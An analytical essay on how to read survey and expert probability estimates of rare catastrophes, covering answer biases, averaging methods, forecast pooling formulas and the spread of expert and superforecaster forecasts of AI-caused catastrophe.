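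Researchers can use such questions to find out which ways of asking get the most accurate answers, because the true rates are known. Karger described a large experiment of this kind led by Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher. By 2024, the first few hundred participants had been more accurate with some ways of asking than others, though Karger didn't know whether the difference would hold up. Even a method that works for bee stings could fail for extinction, which has no known rate.

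Researchers cannot directly test people's estimates of the probability of extinction. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a warning by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody has worked out how to design a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%. They doubted that anyone would live long enough to run one.

### Fifty-fifty, rounding and careless answers

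Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. This can greatly raise the average estimate of a small risk, as it probably did in the survey of Americans after the September 11 attacks. If a fifth of a sample says 50% for this reason, the average is at least 10%, even if everyone else says zero.

Pollsters can try to prevent misleading answers by explaining the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences of its own, told respondents that 50% meant an event was equally likely to happen or not. That may help people who misunderstand percentages, but those who have no estimate still have to give a number. Letting them say "not sure" is probably better. In YouGov's January 2022 poll on Ukraine, 40% of respondents chose that answer.

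The same instructions defined 0% as certainty that something would never happen. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely can't honestly choose zero. If she thinks in whole percentages, her lowest answer is 1%. If she believes the chance is 1 in 100,000, rounding makes her answer a thousand times too high.

People also favour familiar round numbers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey of 395 Americans whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The last two figures are roughly consistent, since a 5% risk every century adds up to about 23% over five centuries. But a constant risk of 1% every 50 years adds up to only about 2% in a century. The respondents were fairly confident in their answers, and their figure for a century is the same 5% that the XPT graduates gave for the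 period to 2100. The two groups could have rounded in the same way, so their agreement doesn't necessarily mean the figure is reliable.

Mistakes in answering also raise the average estimate of a small probability. Suppose everyone in a sample believes the chance of some disaster is 0.1%, but one person in twenty misreads the question and gives a random number between 0 and 100. Those random answers average 50%, so the sample's average is about 2.6%, or 26 times what everyone believes. If everyone had believed the chance was 50%, the same mistakes would not have changed the average.

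Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If nobody expects a disaster but 5% of people tick a box at random, 2.5% will appear to expect it. An election pollster can ignore an error of that size, but it is larger than the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction.

Other people answer carelessly or as a joke. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that in a survey of 300 Americans, some participants didn't take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves. In the poll that 80,000 Hours discussed, people worried about extinction from causes including alien invasion and an "act of God", and 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether they meant "act of God" literally. Some surely did, so a pollster who throws out every strange answer will lose some sincere ones. It is safer to exclude people who fail a simple attention test or contradict themselves.

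Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. To detect this, a pollster can ask half the sample whether they agree that a world war is likely within ten years and the other half whether they agree that it is unlikely. If 40% of the first half and 70% of the second agree, at least 10% of the public would apparently agree with both statements. Questions that offer both "likely" and "unlikely" as answers are less prone to this bias, though the choice of alternatives still matters, as it did in the Roper poll of the 1940s.

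### How the average changes the headline

Suppose 90% of respondents put the chance of extinction this century at 0.1% and the other 10% put it at 50%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. A newspaper could report the same answers in several ways.

| Summary of the answers | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.1% | Public sees 1-in-20 chance of extinction |
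| Median | 0.1% | Typical adult puts extinction risk at 1 in 1,000 |
| Share who said 50% or more | 10% | One in ten say extinction is at least as likely as not |

All three headlines report the answers accurately. Which one best describes what people believe depends on what the 10% who said 50% meant. If they had reasons to think the chance was one half, the median doesn't reflect those reasons. If they meant that they had no idea, nearly all of the 5.1% reflects ignorance. A pollster could find out by asking everyone who says 50% which of the two they mean.

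The mean can also produce a misleading trend. If the share saying 50% rises from 10% to 12%, the mean rises to 6.1% while the median stays at 0.1%. A newspaper could then report that public estimates of the danger have grown by a fifth.

Some researchers prefer the geometric mean, which would be about 0.19% here, but a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* found that between 3% and 6% of the XPT's forecasts of various extinction risks were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. Anyone who uses the geometric mean has to leave out these forecasts or replace them with some small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

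The median can be high as well. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, describes an earlier survey in which it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that about half of respondents answered 15% or more. A headline could fairly have reported either figure.

### Trends and rankings

Mueller's view that trends are meaningful when a question's wording stays fixed still holds despite most of these problems, because roughly as many people will probably round, joke or say "fifty-fifty" each time. So the fall in Gallup's figures between 1983 and 1989 probably reflects a real fall in expectations of war, whatever respondents meant by 50%.

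The size of such a change is harder to interpret. Alarming news could make more people unsure, and if they answer 50% to express this, the average will rise as if they had become more pessimistic. Pollsters can guard against this by reporting, alongside the average, the share of people who answered exactly 50%.

Rankings may hold even when the answer format changes. In the XPT survey, the median for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. Both medians were more than half a million times lower in odds, but the ratio between them hardly changed. People may therefore have had a fairly stable view of how much AI contributed to the danger, even if they had no stable view of its size.

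But people who choose a very low number for extinction from any cause have to choose one no higher for extinction from AI to be consistent. Many could have done so without thinking about AI. A better test would compare several separate dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids, and see whether people rank them the same way in both formats.

A reliable ranking would help a government decide which danger to study first, but it wouldn't help much in deciding how much to spend on the whole list, because the ranking is the same whether the top danger has a 5% chance of happening or a 1 in 15 million chance.

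### Expecting a nuclear war and doing nothing

People's behavior might also show whether they believe the numbers they give. In the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and people in Pittsburgh had estimated a one-in-three chance of such a war. Fiske combined these findings and pointed out that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most of them seldom worried and didn't even sign a petition.

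One explanation is that respondents held this belief only when someone asked. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but treat the event as much more likely than it is once they have to think about it. The Pittsburgh average could also include many answers of 50% that meant "I don't know". If two-thirds of respondents had given that answer and the rest had said zero, the average would have been one third.

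The other explanation is that people meant what they said but seldom thought about it and saw nothing useful to do. Fiske compared them with a friend who had cancer and reason to believe she had a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understood the diagnosis but seldom worried and went on with her normal life, and nobody would conclude from this that she didn't believe her doctors.

Fiske's evidence on antinuclear activists supports this second explanation. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed that citizens could help prevent it, but their opinions and feelings about it were only somewhat stronger than other people's. Some studies found that activists considered nuclear war more likely than other people did, but at least one did not. If both groups gave similar odds, the odds can't explain why only the activists acted. Most people also do little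 about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear war is weak evidence of disbelief.

The answers were also more consistent than they look. Fiske reports that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. A one-third chance over the 40 years a typical adult might have left is about 10% per decade, which most people would call unlikely.

For nuclear war in the 1980s, the second explanation seems better, because Americans had lived with the danger for decades and those who feared it more were less likely to save money. It is less convincing for human extinction by 2100, which many of the XPT graduates had probably never tried to estimate. A stated probability is more likely to be a real belief when people have had years to think about the danger, though a real belief can still be far too high.

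## How to set the weight when catastrophes are rare

A reader can test even a sincerely held estimate against the historical record. Suppose three people had said since 1945 that the chance of a world war was 50%, 5% and 1% per decade, respectively. A claim of p per decade gives one decade without a world war a probability of 1 − p, so it gives the eight such decades since 1945 a probability of (1 − p)⁸. Statisticians call this the claim's likelihood, and it measures how well the claim fits the record.

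| Claimed chance per decade | Chance of one quiet decade | Likelihood after eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Eight decades of peace favour a 5% chance of war per decade over a 50% chance by about 170 to one, which nearly rules out 50%, the highest estimate. They favour 1% over 5% by only 1.4 to one. The peace would have to last about 560 years in total to favour 1% over 5% by ten to one.

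Someone who started out thinking the three claims equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 0.2%, 42% and 58%. Her own estimate for the next decade is the average of the three claims, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. It falls from 19% to 2.8%, and nearly all of that fall comes from discarding the 50% claim.

Eight quiet decades are strong evidence only against estimates above roughly 30% a decade, where the chance of such a record drops below 5%. They can't settle a disagreement between experts who say 5% and superforecasters who say 1%. The calculation assumes that the risk was the same in every decade, so someone who accepts the record and still expects a war needs evidence that the danger has recently grown.

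### Records kept by survivors

An extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any species that studies its own past will find no record of its own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records therefore understate extinction risks. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

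Suppose there are 1,000 planets in that position. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have had an eruption, or one in eleven. Survivors who took this for the true chance, which is one in two, would put it 5.5 times too low. If nobody could survive an eruption, no surviving planet would have one in its past, however great the danger. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that such a record deserves "no confidence" as a guide to the risk.

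Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence that the species is still there. Suppose it has lasted twenty such periods and its geologists find two eruptions. Its chance of lasting that long would have been about 18% if the chance of an eruption were one in eleven per period, but only about 6 in a million if it were 50%.

The geologists can ignore their survival once they have counted the eruptions. The chance that neither of the two eruptions was fatal is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, whether eruptions are common or rare, so survival doesn't help them tell the two rates apart. They can estimate the rate as they would estimate the bias of a coin that landed heads twice in twenty tosses. Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She would have lived to see a fatal eruption, but she has seen the same history as the Earthlings and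 has no reason to draw a different conclusion.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, although he expects some philosophers to dispute his premise that people should trust the known chances without first adjusting for their own existence. If he is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural dangers. He cites a calculation in which our species' 200,000 years of survival favour an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one.

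The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons and other recent inventions, because the record covers only decades. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, a clean record provides no evidence about whether these inventions could cause extinction. If Thomas is right, it provides as much evidence as eight decades without a world war provide about the risk of one, which is still too little to distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk. Evidence about causes avoids the problem. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit instead of relying on craters.

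### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People often check forecasts only after something terrible has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this makes it worthwhile to always predict calamity. Their examples include the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists only in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, the press celebrated the few economists who had predicted it.

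The researchers showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the good forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16.

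The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a disaster occurs once in a hundred years, and one forecaster gives it a 90% chance every year while another gives it 1%. In the year of the disaster, the alarmist's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 and the other's is 0.98, so the alarmist looks much better. Over the whole century, the alarmist averages 0.80 and the other 0.01. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that such a forecaster isn't penalized for exaggerating in quiet years, because nobody is checking.

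The opposite mistake is to look only at quiet years, which favours forecasters who always say zero. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said, as a calibration check does, instead of by what happened. Some scoring rules also emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration, and these rank the good forecaster first again. In most of the simulations, though, they were no better than ordinary scores at telling good forecasts from bad.

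Anyone who bases the public's weight on its record therefore has to include the false alarms. The record should give the 40% who expected another epidemic like Ebola in 2015 some credit for anticipating Covid-19, but it should also count the 47% who expected a new pandemic in 2025.

### Combining 30% with 1%

Suppose the public's estimate of some catastrophe is 30%, the experts' is 1%, and a reader gives the public a weight of one tenth and the experts nine tenths. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, also called a linear pool:

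0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%

The main alternative is to average the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 30% becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429 and 1% becomes 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101. The natural logarithms of these are −0.85 and −4.60. Their weighted average is

0.1 × (−0.85) + 0.9 × (−4.60) = −4.22

Reversing the logarithm gives odds of 0.0147, or about 1 to 68. Dividing 0.0147 by 1.0147 converts these odds to a probability of about 1.4%.

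The results differ because the weighted average combines percentage points and the log-odds method combines ratios. In the average, the public adds three points whatever the experts say, so the answer would still be 3% if the experts had said one in a million. On the log-odds scale, the public's odds are about 42 times the experts', and a weight of one tenth multiplies the experts' odds by the tenth root of 42, which is about 1.45. With an expert forecast of one in a million, this method would give less than four in a million. The gap can be large even with equal weights. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which average 25% but produce about 3% by the log-odds method.

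Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on what the two numbers represent. The average is correct when only one of two cases applies and each number is the probability in its own case. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and each city is equally likely to be meant, the overall probability is 55%.

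The average therefore suits a reader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the experts have completely misunderstood the danger, and that if they have, its true probability is 30%. The second belief is hard to justify, because the public could be wrong even if the experts are too. If the true probability in that case were 5%, the average would be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%, which happens to match the log-odds result.

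The usual defence of log-odds is that they measure the strength of evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes averaging log-odds as averaging the forecasters' evidence. According to Tammet and colleagues, equal weights on the log-odds scale are exactly right when two sources repeat the same evidence. They are also right when each source has independent evidence but doubles its log-odds, for example by claiming odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence supports 4 to 1. Like the geometric mean of survey answers, the method fails if anyone gives a probability of exactly zero.

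If the public and the experts had independent evidence and were both well calibrated, the right approach would be to multiply their odds and divide by the odds that both started from, instead of using either method. Suppose both started from a base rate of 1%. The experts found no evidence that changed their estimate, while the public found evidence that raised theirs to 30%. The combined odds are (0.429 × 0.0101) ÷ 0.0101 = 0.429, or a 30% chance, which is the public's estimate in full. Giving the public a small weight is reasonable only because its estimates are poorly calibrated, rest partly on the same evidence as the experts', or both.

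For rare catastrophes, the log-odds method seems the better default, because the public and experts follow much of the same news and because the method keeps a high public estimate from overriding a very low expert one. But neither method works with a poll that reports only the share of people who call an event likely.

### Errors the public shares with experts

The weight of one tenth in this example comes from a formula that the economists Bates and Granger published in 1969, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, sets out. It gives the weight on the lay estimate that makes the average squared error of the combined estimate as small as possible:

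lay weight = (σE² − ρσLσE) ÷ (σL² + σE² − 2ρσLσE)

Here σL and σE are the typical sizes of the lay and expert errors, ρ is the correlation between them, and ρσLσE measures how much error they share. The weight is the experts' squared error minus the shared error, divided by the sum of both squared errors minus twice the shared error.

The combined error is w times the lay error plus (1 − w) times the expert error, where w is the lay weight. The average square of the combined error is w²σL² + (1 − w)²σE² + 2w(1 − w)ρσLσE, and the formula gives the value of w that minimizes it.

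Suppose, for illustration, that lay errors are three times the size of expert errors, so σL = 3 and σE = 1. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the public's weight is 1 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.1. If ρ is one third, the shared error is ⅓ × 3 × 1 = 1, so the top of the fraction is 1 − 1 = 0 and the public gets no weight.

If people took the experts' estimate and added random errors of their own, the correlation would be one third. The lay estimate would contain all of the experts' error and no new information. The table shows how the best lay weight changes under other assumptions.

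| Correlation of errors | Lay error twice the experts' | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Even independent lay estimates help only a little. If their errors are typically three times as large as the experts', the best weight for them is 0.1, which reduces the typical error of the combined estimate to 0.95, compared with 1 for the experts alone. At a weight of 0.2 the typical error is back to 1, and at one half it is 1.58. Giving the public too much weight can therefore add far more error than ignoring it.

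The negative weights can make sense if a scare raises the experts' estimates slightly and the public's a lot. The gap between the two then indicates how strong the scare is, and a reader could use it to correct the experts' estimates downwards. With a weight of −0.07 on the public's estimate on the log-odds scale, a public estimate of 30% and an expert estimate of 1% combine to about 0.8%. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that the best weight on the less accurate forecast turns negative once the correlation between the two forecasts' errors exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

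Zero is a sensible minimum for the public's weight, because a negative weight would require knowing the correlation between public and expert forecasts much more precisely than anyone does. Kim and colleagues cite research on highly correlated forecasts which found that forbidding negative weights introduces a small bias but makes the weights much more stable.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) states that the formula also assumes neither source tends to err in one direction. Lay estimates of very rare dangers tend to be too high, so a reader should first lower them by as much as similar past estimates overshot. If she doesn't know that amount, she has reason to give them even less weight. She should also measure errors in log-odds rather than percentage points.

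Economists have trouble estimating these weights even with long records of past errors. *Forecast combinations* reports that methods that ignore correlations have done better than those that try to estimate them, and Kim and colleagues note that estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. These findings support weighting several expert panels of similar skill equally, but not treating the public as one more panel, because it has been much less accurate in direct comparisons. For extinction there are no past errors to measure, so the threefold error and the correlation both have to be judgments, and it is better to try several values of each in the formula.

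### Probability and the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, thinks that this whole effort to improve probabilities misses the point. In 2022 he and two co-authors called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the probability that a loss will exceed some threshold from the expected loss once it does. If K is the threshold and P(x) is the chance of a loss greater than x, then

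expected loss from events above K = K × P(K) + the sum of P(x) over all losses x above K

The sum is an integral. The first term treats every such event as if it only just reached the threshold. The second adds the losses beyond the threshold, which are often the larger part.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. The first million deaths contribute 1% of a million, or 10,000, to the expected toll. Suppose also that the chance halves whenever the death toll doubles, so there is a 0.5% chance of more than 2 million deaths. Each doubling then adds about 6,900 expected deaths. Added up to the world's population of about 8 billion, the deaths beyond the first million contribute roughly 90,000. A forecaster who got the 1% exactly right would have given a policymaker enough information to calculate only a tenth of the expected deaths.

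Taleb and his co-authors say that the distributions for wars and pandemics have even fatter tails than this, so the chance of an event falls even more slowly as its size increases. If losses had no upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite. World population limits deaths, but the second term is still very large. Probability and expected loss can also move in opposite directions. If the chance of a major war fell from 2% to 1% while its likely toll rose from 2 million to 10 million, the expected deaths would rise from 40,000 to 100,000.

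Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied to the "masquerade" charge that the tournaments were never meant to measure such extremes. The organizers chose questions about events with a roughly 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that the benefits of their methods may shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how far those benefits extend.

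Tetlock and colleagues argue that precaution also depends on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Without some judgment of how likely a disaster is, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasts also reduce false alarms. In their illustration, based roughly on tournament results, a superforecaster who wants to catch 84% of real threats must also raise the alarm about 50% of harmless ones, compared with 67% for an ordinary forecaster. They consider forecasting and precaution complementary, which Taleb and colleagues flatly deny.

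Tetlock's group asks what a prudent American president would have done differently in late 2019 if he had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb's group, by contrast, asks whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%.

Tammet and colleagues describe a standard rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs a twentieth of that loss, it is worth taking when the probability is above 5%. A rise from 1% to 10% would therefore change the decision, unlike a rise from 15% to 17%. Tetlock is right that decisions need probabilities, but Taleb is also right that the probability of crossing a threshold doesn't establish how large the loss would be.

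Under this rule, even a low probability can also justify strong precautions. If a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution that prevents it costs 5, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%. The experts' 1% estimate is enough to justify it without relying on the public's 30%.

A cautious reader who raises the 1% to, say, 4% because the disaster would be so terrible counts its seriousness twice, since the rule already includes the size of the loss. At 1% she should pay up to 10 units for the precaution, but at 4% she would pay up to 40 and have less to spend on other dangers. Any special dread of such a disaster should also be counted in the size of the loss, not in the probability.

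Clancy separates the forecast of catastrophe from the value placed on the future in his study of whether faster scientific progress is worth the added risk from engineered viruses. He calculates that the XPT experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should oppose speeding up science. If the superforecasters are right, someone would have to value the future vastly more than that to justify the same caution. Two people who accept the same forecast could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they value the future differently.

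## How reliable expert forecasts of AI catastrophe are

The formulas for combining lay and expert estimates need an expert estimate, but the many expert estimates for AI catastrophe disagree. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. These forecasts are now old. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

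In 2023 a much larger survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the 5% isn't comparable with the 3% that the XPT's experts gave for extinction.

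Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the closest successor to the XPT's forecasts, which the LEAP panel made in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The panel used the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying) but made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

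| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even when they assumed rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave about the same odds for 2050 and 2100 as the XPT's AI experts had given without that assumption. The two panels consisted of different people, so the comparison doesn't show that four years of AI development reassured anyone. If the two LEAP scenarios are equally likely, and anything in between is ignored, the figures average about 6% by 2100.

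Superforecasters take some kinds of harm from AI seriously. In the same wave, they gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

A broader definition of catastrophe also produces much higher figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports that all 24 risks were above 5%. If each had exactly a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 71%.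 LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress.

The two panels may not disagree much about what will happen, since a financial loss that killed nobody would count in one study but not in the other. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

### Warnings from laboratory staff

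In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. He gave this estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His figure is more than 25 times the XPT superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI over the rest of the century.

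Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody has calculated them from a record of similar events, but the same is true of the superforecasters' 0.38%. She also restates Hubinger's ten-year estimate as one for 2030, which shows how easily a forecast's deadline can be misreported. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

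That November, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported a warning by AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. A "risk to humanity" could mean extinction, a catastrophe or something less, so a reader of the headline can't compare the 50% with any figure in the table.

Other insiders gave no number. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. His earlier estimate of AI doom was 46%, as listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), but "meaningful" is too vague to show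 whether he has since raised or lowered it.

Staff at AI laboratories may have seen evidence from unreleased systems, which is a good reason to listen to them. But outsiders can't check that evidence if staff share only a probability, and reporters are more likely to quote an employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% than one who puts it at 0.1%.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The XPT's short-run questions are a partial check on how well the two groups understood AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four tests of AI ability. Three are standard benchmarks, and the fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

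| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one. But all four depended on the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between two to one and four to one.

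The experts may also expect more change in general. They expected too much carbon capture and were further off than the superforecasters. In LEAP, when the two groups differ, the experts again tend to predict more AI progress.

Experts were still underestimating AI progress in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out that the jump was less dramatic than it looked, because 33% meant 5 of 15 problems and earlier systems had together already solved three of them.

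Underestimating progress could also mean underestimating the danger. Hadshar reports that the XPT's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI of roughly human ability or transformative power would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster who now thinks such AI will come sooner should probably raise her estimate. But even the higher estimate was well below the experts' 3%, so different expectations about progress explain only part of the gap.

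### Accuracy and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-run risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives readers little reason to trust the higher estimates of catastrophe over the lower ones, or the reverse.

This undermines both the argument that the superforecasters' record makes their 0.38% more credible than the experts' 3%, and the argument that people who worry about AI have earned trust by foreseeing its progress. Benchmark scores can be predicted well by following trends in computing power and past results. Forecasting extinction also requires judgments that none of the 38 questions tested, about what goals a very capable AI would have, whether it could kill people in remote places and how governments would respond.

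The result doesn't prove that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, because a study with at most 169 participants would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shared their view.

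More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would favour the experts' view of progress by nine to one, but it would be only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

### Who answers the surveys

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The 42% covers all 89 experts, including those on nuclear weapons and disease, but a similar share among the AI experts could have raised their median a lot. If 42% of the AI experts had attended a meetup and all of them gave higher estimates than the rest, only about 14% of the rest would have exceeded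 the group's median.

People may also have joined the movement because they had already studied AI and found it dangerous. In that case their attendance follows from their judgment and is no reason to discount it. But an organiser who recruits through such networks will reach few of the researchers who studied the same arguments and rejected them. Experts also dropped out of the tournament far more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), and those who stayed may have cared more about these risks.

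Large surveys reach more kinds of researcher, but few of the people invited reply. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to take the survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 7.6% started it, and 4,260 responses were usable. Suppose that 20% of all researchers are very worried about extinction, and that 15% of them reply to a survey on the subject, compared with 5% of the others. The response rate would be 7%, and 43% of the replies would come from the very worried.

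In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, in a survey that wasn't presented as being about extinction. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. The team criticises the 2023 survey for asking researchers to predict the future as if they had privileged knowledge, and notes that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. But their own question can't replace a probability estimate, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may reasonably worry more about fraud or disinformation, which she can already see.

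Support for a policy can't be treated as a forecast of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want this because of worries about unemployment or surveillance and still think extinction very unlikely.

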